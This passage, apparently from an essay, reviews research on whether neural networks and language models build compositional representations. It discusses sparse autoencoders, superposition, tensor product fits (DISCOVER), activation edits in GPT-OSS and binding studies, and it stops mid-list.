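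Such examples make it implausible that language models only retrieve stored sentences, but they don't establish strong systematicity. As Vegner and colleagues note, testing for that requires knowing which words occurred in which positions during training, and researchers usually can't see what large models were trained on. A large model may do well on COGS because the ordinary text it was trained on already contained the supposedly new structures.

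### Structure without generalisation

Some models seem to encode more than their answers show. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested older open models on inferences with adjectives. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The models' answers were often poor, and neither larger size nor training to follow instructions reliably improved them. Yet a simple classifier predicted the right answers from the models' internal activations better than chance. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the task, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the models use this information.

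Networks trained on COGS often get a sentence wrong when a word appears in a role it never had in training, such as "hedgehog" as an object. This is especially puzzling given the tensor product structure that McCoy and colleagues report in trained networks, which should let a network represent a hedgehog as an object without having seen it in that role. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that transformers' early scores on COGS were 96–99% for sentences like those in training and 16–35% for the new kinds.

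McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for the combinations it meets in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns a vector for each word from the text around it. In a well-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Later researchers have questioned how well this arithmetic works, but the illustration doesn't depend on it. Word2vec is a lookup table, and the relationships between its vectors come entirely from training, not from its design. If the training text had never included "queen", training would not have shaped a vector for it, and the arithmetic would fail.

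McCoy and colleagues suggest that a more complex network might likewise have a well-structured code for "hedgehog" as a subject and a poor one for "hedgehog" as an object, but they leave this possibility for future work to investigate. Vegner and colleagues raise the other possibility, that the code is sound but later parts of the network fail to use it. Researchers could distinguish the two by examining the code for a new combination that the network gets wrong. The errors that Chalmers's RAAM made on new sentences arose in encoding and decoding, which fits McCoy and colleagues' suggestion better.

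If that suggestion is right, the codes a network learned in training could all be compositional in that they fit the tensor product formula, without the network being functionally compositional in van Gelder's sense. This would happen if the network could build codes only for combinations in its training data, because its procedure would not be general.

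## Interpretability methods that assume separable features

Examining a network's codes requires some idea of what their parts might be, a requirement the philosopher Ryan Nefdt has posed as a puzzle. If the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts, there must be meaningful parts, and anyone checking whether a network composes meanings has to identify them. Engineers know a network's architecture and training rule, but not which parts of a sentence, or of the patterns that one layer passes to the next, the trained network treats as meaningful. Correct outputs don't show that the network composes meanings, since a phrase-book machine could produce them too.

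Nefdt counts a word as a meaningful part of a sentence only if it plays a significant role in determining the meaning of the whole. The "it" in "It is raining" occurs in the sentence but does not play such a role.

Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally, often assumes that the meaningful parts are features, concepts that each have their own direction in a network's activation space. If this is right, researchers can solve the puzzle in practice by finding and labeling the directions.

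### Activations as sums of features

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the assumption as a formula:

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here x is an activation vector, vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode information this way.

McCoy and colleagues give an example with two units. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the code for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). Each word uses both units, so the representation is distributed. But "dogs" adds the same vector to the code for every sentence it appears in, and subtracting (2.0, −0.3) removes it. So although a feature has no units of its own, it is closer to a classical constituent than a prime factor of a Gödel number is.

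The dot product of x and vᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. The measurement is exact if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer of 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 such directions. Many researchers think that networks use superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. The directions then overlap slightly, so the measurement of one feature includes some interference from the others. The interference stays small as long as most features are absent from any one input.

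In the extreme case, two features share a single unit. Suppose a positive activation means a text is in French and a negative one means it mentions a dog. A network can read the first feature by replacing negative values with 0, and the second by reversing the sign first. This fails only when both features are present and partly cancel. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, that happens in one text in 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this kind of decoder recovers nearly all the variation in both features as they become rarer, whereas a linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

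Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues point out that this can also happen without superposition, if the feature directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the units. In the mixed tensor product code for "John loves Mary", for example, the roles are at right angles, but every unit mixes the two names.

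### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

The features of a trained network are usually unknown, and the most popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder. Like Pollack's RAAM, it is a network that learns to reproduce its input. But RAAM's middle layer is smaller than its input, and a sparse autoencoder's is usually much larger, with one unit for each feature it can represent. The training works as follows:

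1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the network they want to study and record the activation vectors, h, at one layer.
2. The autoencoder's encoder turns each vector into a list of feature strengths, z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ). The function σ removes negative values and helps to make most of the strengths zero.
3. The decoder reconstructs the vector as ĥ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction for one feature, and the columns together are the dictionary.
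4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, which is the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty for using many features or large strengths.
5. Researchers examine the texts that activate each feature and give it a label, such as "punctuation marks".

Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as keeping only the 64 largest strengths.

The loss therefore favors accurate reconstruction from a few features at a time. It has no term for whether the studied network uses those features or whether they are the simplest concepts available. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "square" the direction (0, 1), so the code for a red square is (1, 1). If the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, reconstructing this code from the two features incurs a penalty of 2. A single "red square" feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the code just as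 well with a penalty of 1.41. When red squares are common, adding this compound feature to the dictionary can lower the loss even if the network built the compound from two parts.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls sparse autoencoders correlational. Their dictionaries describe patterns in a network's activations, and researchers must then edit a feature to learn whether it affects what the network does.

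### What addition leaves out

Plain addition runs into the binding problem, since John, (2, 1), and Mary, (1, 3), sum to (3, 4) whichever of them loves the other. It might seem enough to add features for the roles as well. With the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and the verb left out, the sums are:

- John loves Mary: (2, 1) + (1, 1) + (1, 3) + (1, −1) = (5, 4)
- Mary loves John: (1, 3) + (1, 1) + (2, 1) + (1, −1) = (5, 4)

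The sum shows that the sentence has a subject and an object and mentions John and Mary, but not which name has which role. Longer vectors would not help, because the same four vectors are added whichever name is the subject. The role has to change the vector for John before the vectors are added, as it does when the tensor product multiplies the two.

A transformer partly avoids the problem of order by keeping a separate vector for each word. But attention blends these vectors, and the one for a full stop can capture much of the sentence before it, so the problem returns in that vector.

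Building on work by Feng and Steinhardt, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a network might also mark two words as belonging together by giving their vectors matching identifiers, like the reference numbers that link records in a database. These identifiers could be effectively random, as long as different ones are far enough apart, so a search for meaningful directions could miss them completely. Wattenberg and Viégas call such information "dark matter".

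### One feature for each word in each role

The hypothesis could still hold if a network had one feature for John-as-subject and another for John-as-object, instead of a feature for John and a feature for the subject role. The sum for "John loves Mary" would then contain John-as-subject and Mary-as-object, and the sum for "Mary loves John" would contain Mary-as-subject and John-as-object.

A scheme with a separate feature for each noun-role pair needs 160 unrelated features for 80 nouns and 2 roles. A scheme that combines nouns with roles needs only 82 vectors, one for each noun and role. A third role would add 80 features to the first scheme and one vector to the second. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to use the first scheme, since every possible pairing of a word with a position would need its own representation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective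 on Language Model Representations*, likewise call the number of concepts required for natural language hopelessly large.

Superposition lets a network store many more features than it has units, so the number of features alone is a weaker objection than it looks. The effect on learning matters more. If the 160 features are unrelated, learning about "hedgehog" as a subject does nothing to create a feature for "hedgehog" as an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized "John-subject" and "John-object" for the same reason. Unrelated features would also produce the errors that networks make on COGS when a familiar noun appears in a new role, so those errors are some evidence that small networks use such features, at least in part.

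### Reusable parts or a longer list?

A tensor product is also a sum. Written as lists of four numbers, the tables from the earlier example are:

- John as subject: (2, 2, 1, 1)
- John as object: (2, −2, 1, −1)
- Mary as subject: (1, 1, 3, 3)
- Mary as object: (1, −1, 3, −3)

The vector for "John loves Mary" is the sum of the first and last vectors, (3, 1, 4, −2). A sparse autoencoder trained on many such sentences could find all these directions and reconstruct every sentence from them. The disagreement is therefore about whether the added items factor into fillers and roles that the network reuses, not about whether networks add features.

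A dictionary can hide this factoring. In the list above, John as subject is at right angles to John as object, since their dot product is 4 − 4 + 1 − 1 = 0. But John as subject has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to Mary as subject, where 1 would mean the same direction. A researcher comparing these directions would have no reason to think that the two John entries concern the same person.

Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo" features. They show how these could arise if a network encodes a pair of items x and y as Ax + By, where A and B are matrices for the first and second positions, as in the linear version of RAAM. A search for features would then find each concept twice, once transformed by A and once by B. If the network instead compresses a tensor product of two vectors, m concepts can produce m² features. Some of these combinations would be too rare to find. For example,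 texts about inspiring things and texts about architecture might both be common enough to yield features, even if texts about inspiring architecture are not.

Wattenberg and Viégas see possible signs of this in a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. It had no single feature for English prepositions, but it had one for prepositions in scientific and statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural. The poetry feature could also result from the ordinary bias towards compounds.

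As a test, they suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many of the duplicates. The sign change that swaps subject and object in the tensor product example is such a transformation. But in a space of 80 or more dimensions, some linear transformation will map any 80 independent vectors to any other 80, so finding one would mean little unless it also worked for nouns that were not used to find it.

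*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes PolySAE, a sparse autoencoder that adds products of two or three features to the decoder. These products are meant to help distinguish a compound concept from the mere co-occurrence of its parts, which a standard sparse autoencoder cannot do. They add roughly 3% more parameters when PolySAE is applied to GPT-2 small.

### Factoring the features of a board game

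Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for factors in a set of known features. They studied a transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello to predict the next legal moves. Earlier work had shown that the network represents the board, even though it was given only lists of moves. Its activations can be used to tell whether each of the 64 squares is empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent. This takes one direction per state for each square, or 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

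Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector for each square and one for each of the three states a square can have. A learned transformation turned the network's activations into a table, and the probe read a square's state by multiplying the table by that square's vector and each state's vector. In their compact version, each square's vector had 52 numbers and each state's had 2. This version matched the 99% accuracy of a probe with 192 separate directions, one for each pairing of square and state, and used 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. A general-purpose compression of the 192 directions to about the same size reached only 85%.

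The compact probe's accuracy is not enough to show that the network itself uses squares and colours as parts. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with artificial codes that gave every square-and-colour pair its own random vector. These codes therefore had no shared parts, yet a factored probe trained on them also reached 99% accuracy.

The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. In the probe trained on the real network, about 60% of each square's nearest vectors belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random codes. Something in the network's activations therefore reflects the layout of the board, which 192 unrelated features would not.

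Lee and colleagues also edited the activations to change the contents of squares, and checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the new board. Edits with separate directions and with the factored probe both left almost no errors. A successful edit shows that the network uses the information, but because both kinds of edit worked, the results do not show which description of that information is right. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network computes tensor products or natively represents the board in that form.

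### Explaining the success of feature methods

Zhang and McCoy reason that if networks encode structure as tensor products, methods that assume separate features should still work. They tested six language and embedding models on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", using 77 occupations and 5 verbs. One feature for each word in each role would make 159 features (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs). Their model instead used 82 word vectors and 3 role vectors, followed by a linear transformation trained to fit each network's activations.

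From this one fitted model they derived substitutes for several standard tools:

- **Linear probes.** A linear probe is a weighted sum that reads a property from an activation vector, such as which word is the subject. Unbinding is also a weighted sum, so Zhang and McCoy could calculate the probes instead of training them. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** They calculated a dictionary with one entry for each word in each role. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the activations on average, slightly less than trained dictionaries did. To measure the quality of an entry, they asked how often it was more active for a sentence containing its concept than for one without it. The calculated dictionaries scored between 95% and almost 100%, and ordinary trained ones between 73% and 98%, although only the calculated ones had the list of concepts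 in advance.
- **Activation patching.** In this technique, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", copying from the "linguist" version can make the model answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy calculated the difference between the two subjects from their model instead of running the second sentence, and the effects were almost identical.

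The derivations show that tensor products also predict the success of these tools, so that success is not evidence for unrelated features, and much of it is not evidence against them either. Zhang and McCoy also derive the kind of arithmetic that a linear RAAM's codes allow, but this arithmetic works equally well if each word in each role is an indivisible feature.

Their fitted model could reproduce a network that had only indivisible features. In the patching experiments, each word vector had 128 numbers and each role vector had 4. With 82 words and 3 roles, these dimensions are enough for all the word-in-role products to be linearly independent, so the linear transformation could turn each product into any vector. The best evidence for reusable parts is therefore the model's performance on word-role pairings left out of the fitting. Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory test in which the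 model generalised to such pairings.

### Are learned features natural units?

Even without the problem of roles, it is doubtful that a dictionary's entries correspond to the parts a network uses. One difficulty is that features split into narrower ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate entries for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Enlarging the dictionary worsens the splitting. If the network treats all punctuation alike, the dictionary may then lack the most useful concept.

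In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. A dictionary may have one entry for female names and another for "Lily". On a text containing "Lily", training penalizes using both entries more than using one. Training can avoid the extra penalty by building the general meaning into the "Lily" entry and switching the general entry off for "Lily", so the general entry now means "female name except Lily". The dictionary's descriptions of "Lily" and "Jane" then share no entries, even if the network represents both as female names in the same way.

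The opposite error also occurs, as in the "red square" example. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that many dictionary entries are approximate mixtures of a smaller set of more basic ones. An entry that looks elementary at one dictionary size may therefore be a compound at another.

Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared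 in almost none, and few were in between.

Removing a set of stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues found, however, that the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not simply noise. Each run divided that region into different directions. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a vector has no unique breakdown into parts is therefore a practical problem for these features. *Aligned Training* (2026) also reports that standard sparse autoencoders often learn substantially different dictionaries, and proposes a training method that makes them agree more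 closely. Closer agreement would make the results easier to reproduce, but it would not by itself show that the shared directions are the network's own units.

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Lee and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Describing a point on the circle takes two coordinates, and no pair of axes is better than any other. A sparse autoencoder could cover the circle with many equally good sets of directions, which would also explain some of the differences between runs.

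Readable feature labels are weak evidence that a network is built from those features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders trained on a transformer with random, untrained weights yielded features with plausible interpretations. Shi and colleagues describe another control, in which researchers kept each autoencoder's dictionary directions close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

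### Evidence that separable units do real work

The main evidence for features comes from editing activations. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues, who found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model. When they strengthened it, the model became fixated on the bridge. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that reading and editing activations along single directions has been surprisingly effective in many settings. It adds that sparse autoencoder features do not consistently beat simpler linear methods at detecting concepts, so this success supports linear directions more than any particular dictionary of features.

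Edits like these meet Nefdt's requirement that a part make a difference, but they test one concept at a time. A model can have a useful direction for the bridge without a general way to represent what the bridge is next to. Wattenberg and Viégas also explain why the best direction for detecting a concept may control it poorly. If a layer adds transformed information about the previous word to the current word's vector, toxic language could appear along two directions, one for each word. A probe might detect it along one direction, while the network's next word depends mostly on the other.

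*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) makes a broader case for separable units. Its examples are small components, from single units to groups of attention heads, that contribute causally to how a model handles one grammatical construction. In an older translation system, changing one unit's activation turned the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" from *las partes interesadas* into *los partidos interesados*. The article, noun and adjective all switched from feminine to masculine, and the translation remained grammatical. In BERT, a language model from 2018, one attention head links possessives to their nouns, connecting "its" to "plant" in "its giant Renton, Wash., plant".

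Boleda calls these units near-discrete because they have sharp effects but rarely work alone or do only one thing. A manual study of the attention heads in GPT-2 small found that about 90% responded to several unrelated properties. Boleda takes the remaining 10% as a sign that models learn symbol-like processing where language is regular, since nothing in the models' design forces any head to specialise. She thinks models represent fuzzier matters, such as word meaning, in a more distributed way.

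A unit for gender is not a constituent like "John". It contributes a property to a phrase, but it doesn't show how the network represents who did what. Another of Boleda's examples comes closer to showing this. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Researchers traced this prediction to a group of attention heads that identify the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. This procedure depends on how the names are arranged rather than on which names they are, so it is evidence of a structure-sensitive operation. Its components are less separable than this description suggests, because when the researchers disabled some of the heads, others partly compensated.

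## Fitting and editing role-filler structure in trained networks

GPT-2's procedure for picking out "Mary" depends on the arrangement of the names, so its activations must record that arrangement. One precise proposal is that networks do this with tensor products. To test it, McCoy and colleagues fit a tensor product to a trained network's vectors, substitute the fitted vectors for the network's own, and check whether the network behaves as before. They call the method DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". McCoy introduced it in 2019 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and the 2026 paper extends it to language models.

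### How DISCOVER works

The simplest example is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder reads the letters and produces one vector. A decoder then produces the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must record both which letters occur and where. DISCOVER analyses it in four steps:

1. Researchers choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each letter a role. The letters themselves are the fillers.
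2. They build a second model that computes W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b from the fillers and roles of each list. All of its numbers start out random.
3. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the result is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list. The network under study does not change.
4. For new lists, the researchers give the decoder the fitted vector instead of the encoder's. The approximation accuracy is the proportion of lists for which the decoder still produces the whole output correctly.

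The last step is needed because a fitted vector could be numerically close to the original and still lack the small differences that the decoder relies on.

A role scheme is a hypothesis about what the network keeps track of. McCoy and colleagues tried five, which assign these roles to the letters of Q M Z C:

| Letter | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
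| Q | first | fourth-to-last | (0, 3) | start, M | present |
| M | second | third-to-last | (1, 2) | Q, Z | present |
| Z | third | second-to-last | (2, 1) | M, C | present |
| C | fourth | last | (3, 0) | Z, end | present |

A bidirectional role gives the number of letters on each side, so Q has none before it and three after it. The bag of words gives every letter the same role, so it records no order.

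McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the reversing network. With bidirectional roles, the approximation accuracy was at least 99.98% for every copy. Accuracy was nearly as high with right-to-left roles but poor with left-to-right roles.

That failure shows that a tensor product can't fit every set of vectors. If a network used left-to-right roles, its code for Q M Z, minus its code for Q S, plus its code for V S, would equal its code for V M Z, because Q comes first in both Q M Z and Q S and its two contributions cancel. But if the network counts from the end, Q is third-to-last in Q M Z and second-to-last in Q S, so the contributions don't cancel. The network's vectors then violate the equation, and no choice of numbers can make left-to-right roles fit them.

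### Four architectures and three tasks

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). With bidirectional roles, mean accuracy was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations. The lowest mean, 0.973, was for a transformer trained to reverse lists through a bottleneck. Its decoder received only the vector at the first letter, so that vector had to encode the whole list. The ordinary transformers are a weaker test because they keep a vector for every letter, and each vector may need to hold only one filler and its role.

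Left-to-right roles generally fitted the copying networks better than right-to-left roles did, while right-to-left roles generally fitted the reversing networks better. Neither fitted most of the interleaving networks. The size of the fitted model does not explain these differences. The bidirectional scheme fitted better than the neighbours scheme in all twelve cases, although it has only 21 roles and the neighbours scheme has 729.

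McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to put letters into alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. The bag of words fitted these networks reasonably well, so DISCOVER does not find order in every case. Bidirectional roles still fitted most of them better, which suggests that the networks kept some information about the original order.

### Sentences in a full stop

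A language model produces one vector per layer for each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), not a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues studied the vectors at the full stop because, in the models they tested, each token's vectors depend only on that token and the text before it, and the full stop is the first token after the sentence's last word.

For each of seven open models, a new decoder was trained to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. The decoders always reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly. They typically reproduced more than 85% of noun lists and more than 50% of complex sentences word for word.

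They then gave this decoder fitted vectors. With roles for subject, verb and object, it again got every simple sentence right. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors and much better than a scheme in which each word's role was the word before it, although that scheme had 301 roles and the bidirectional one had 12.

The complex sentences included passives and subordinate clauses, so a word's place in the sentence did not determine its grammatical function. McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional roles with syntactic ones, such as "adjective describing the subject of the main verb". The bidirectional roles fitted substantially better in all seven models. This might have been because the decoder's task was to reproduce the words in order, but bidirectional roles still did best when they trained new decoders to produce the sentence's grammatical analysis instead.

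The full stop therefore seems to encode mainly a string of words, from which a decoder can recover the grammar. This is less structure than Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. "John" is the subject of both "John loves Mary" and "Yesterday John met Mary", but it is the first word in one and the second in the other.

For complex sentences, the decoder was often more accurate on fitted vectors than on real ones. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder was trained only on real vectors, but its accuracy was 0.71 on those and 0.96 on the fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have a noisy tensor product structure, that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, and that the fitted vectors have it without the noise.

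This is plausible, but the comparison favours the fitted vectors because DISCOVER builds them from the correct words in the correct positions, while a real vector contains only what the language model has retained. The higher score suggests that the decoder responds mainly to the part of the vector that a tensor product describes. It does not mean that DISCOVER recovered information missing from the original.

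Role-filler fits can leave much of the variation in a network's activations unexplained. Zhang and McCoy's fits explained an average of 94% of the variation in small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences. For activations at the full stop in three language models, they report only that the fits explained over 60%, even though every sentence had the same simple form.

### Replacing the vectors of a working model

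Results from a newly trained decoder don't show that the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, could still perform six tasks with fitted vectors in place of its own: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the vectors for each problem in all 25 layers and let GPT-OSS produce the answer.

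Each token's vector can include information about earlier tokens, so the researchers needed a hypothesis about what each one contained. In their most detailed scheme, a vector encodes its own token and all the earlier ones, and each role records the positions of both tokens. For "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains three fillers:

- "The", as the subject's article in relation to the verb
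- "spy", as the subject noun in relation to the verb
- "helped", as the verb in relation to itself

The positions depend on the task. In the Python problems, for example, one position is "second letter of the list called x".

This scheme fitted best on all six tasks. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic, compared with GPT-OSS using its own vectors. Schemes that put only one token in each vector did worse, which is evidence that GPT-OSS's vectors combine several tokens. On the three language tasks, however, the detailed scheme was only slightly better than linear positions, and it had more roles. These scores alone are therefore weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles.

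### Moving a word by editing its role

If a vector is a sum of filler-role products, researchers should be able to replace one filler by subtracting its product and adding another. Soulos and colleagues introduced this technique, constituent surgery, in 2020. For example, subtracting "Z in third place" from the vector for Q M Z and adding "U in third place" should make the network behave as if its input had been Q M U. The edit may change every number in the vector, because no group of numbers represents Z alone.

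The same method can move a word. Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, and researchers want it to answer as if the economists were the polite ones. Let "polite" be (1, 2), the subject-adjective role (1, 1) and the object-adjective role (1, −1), and leave out the transformation W. The products are:

- polite as object adjective: rows (1, −1) and (2, −2)
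- polite as subject adjective: rows (1, 1) and (2, 2)

Subtracting the first and adding the second is the same as adding a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 4). This moves "polite" and leaves every other word's contribution unchanged.

In GPT-OSS, the edit has to change many vectors. The vectors at "tourists" and the full stop contain "polite" in its old role, so the edit replaces that role with the new one. The vectors at "economists" and "stopped" contain nothing about "polite", which comes later in the input, but they would if the sentence began "The polite economists", so the edit has to add it. McCoy and colleagues edit every vector that their fitted model predicts would differ, in every layer.

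GPT-OSS then gave the intended answer 98.0% of the time when the edit moved an adjective, 89.2% when it moved a prepositional phrase and 95.8% when it moved a relative clause. Across the six tasks, the 31 kinds of edit had a mean accuracy of 90.3%. In one arithmetic example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time.

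McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors of the word they wanted to change. Replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less well. This is probably because GPT-OSS can attend to a word's own token when copying it, so traces of the old word elsewhere make little difference. A word's position, however, is a relation to other words. If only the vectors at "polite" change, they link "polite" to the economists, but the vectors at "tourists" still link it to the tourists.

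These edits might work by changing a word's place in the string rather than its grammatical role. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

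Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but they make different grammatical changes. If only linear position mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. For sentences with prepositional phrases like these, the matching edit succeeded at least 94% of the time and the mismatched one at most 7%, which is good evidence for grammatical roles. The evidence from relative clauses is less clear. Mismatched edits succeeded up to 61% of the time, so linear position probably matters there too.

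### Combinations left out of the fit

Even successful edits don't show that "polite" and "subject adjective" are reusable parts, because the edits would work just as well if every filler-role pair were indivisible. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested their fitted models on pairs left out of the fitting. For example, they fitted a model to lists that never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, and then tested it on A M C D Q W. The network's own training had included all these combinations. If the network's code for "A in first place" is unrelated to its codes for A elsewhere and for other letters in first place, the fitted model can't predict it.

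They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose the decoder places M, Q and W correctly and identifies the other letters as A, C and D, but has to guess their positions. Three letters can fill three positions in six ways, so the guess is right one time in six. With n unseen pairs, the baseline is 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two pairs and 1/24 for four. With one unseen pair it is 1, because only one position is left, so only cases with two or more unseen pairs are informative.

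McCoy and colleagues checked the method on two artificial encoders. One built tensor products, and the other gave every letter-position pair an unrelated random vector. DISCOVER fitted both encoders well when the fitting had included all the pairs. With unseen pairs, it succeeded on the tensor products and failed completely on the unrelated vectors. Testing on unseen pairs can therefore distinguish reusable parts from indivisible pairs, which an ordinary good fit can't do.

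Most of the trained networks passed. The only letter network that failed was the ordinary transformer that interleaved lists. All seven language models passed at the full stop, although the first layer sometimes did no better than the baseline. GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic. In a preliminary test with two unseen pairs, arithmetic reached only 43%, below the baseline of 50%. This may be because GPT-OSS treats a digit and its position as a single unit, or because the problems use so few digits that the fitted model had too little to learn from.

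Success on the full stops depended on penalising the fitted model for using many dimensions. In the three language models where McCoy and colleagues tested both settings, accuracy on unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The penalty can't create a pattern in the network's vectors, so the improvement isn't just a result of adjusting the method to get the desired answer. Many fitted models match the familiar pairs equally well, and the penalty favours one that reuses its parts. If that model also predicts the vectors for other pairs, the network's vectors must be related in the way the model describes.

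The test does not show that a network could encode a combination missing from its own training, which is the difficulty with "hedgehog" on COGS.

### What a good fit leaves open

Researchers using DISCOVER have to choose the roles by hand, so a poor fit may mean only that they guessed wrong. (The 2020 version could learn its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues preferred to test specific hypotheses.) A good fit doesn't show that the network uses every distinction in the role scheme. For example, bidirectional roles, which count position from both ends, can fit a network that counts only from the left if all roles with the same number of letters before them get the same vector, however many letters come after. In five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the best scheme has more than 1,000 roles, but the network may use a much simpler scheme contained within it.

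Each fitted model also covers only one task, with inputs from a small set of templates, and a short conventional program could do any of the tasks perfectly. The results don't show that the same roles would describe GPT-OSS's vectors when it reads a novel or an argument.

Finally, DISCOVER describes finished vectors without explaining how a network computes them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to studying a feather's structure rather than how feathers grow. Most networks have no built-in operation that forms tensor products, so their ordinary operations must produce the same result. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that makes systematic thought possible, and describing the vectors it produces is only part of explaining that mechanism.

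### Other studies of binding in language models

Several other recent studies examine how networks track which items are bound together. They support the claim that some networks represent these bindings, but not that all networks do, or that one general scheme explains how networks use them.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue patterns. The correct word after "sun moon" is "sun" if the example before it was "cat dog cat" (ABA), and "moon" if it was "cat dog dog" (ABB). To swap the role of the third word, they subtracted the average vector for that position in one pattern and added the average for the other. They then measured how often the network's answer changed to match the other pattern.

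The edit almost never changed the answer in networks trained on 200 examples, which also didn't generalise to new problems, but it always did in networks trained on 100,000. Some accurate networks lacked this mechanism. When each word always played the same role in training, networks still got nearly every problem of the same kind right, but the edit had almost no effect. A network's success on a task is therefore not enough to show that it represents roles, even when the task seems to require them. Architecture mattered much less than the variety of the training data, since even simple networks without attention developed the mechanism.

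Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models retrieve one item of a pair. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the first. The model's answer then shows what the vector contained:

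- "Jam" means that it contained a position, since Ann is second in the second text and Joe, who loves jam, is second in the first.
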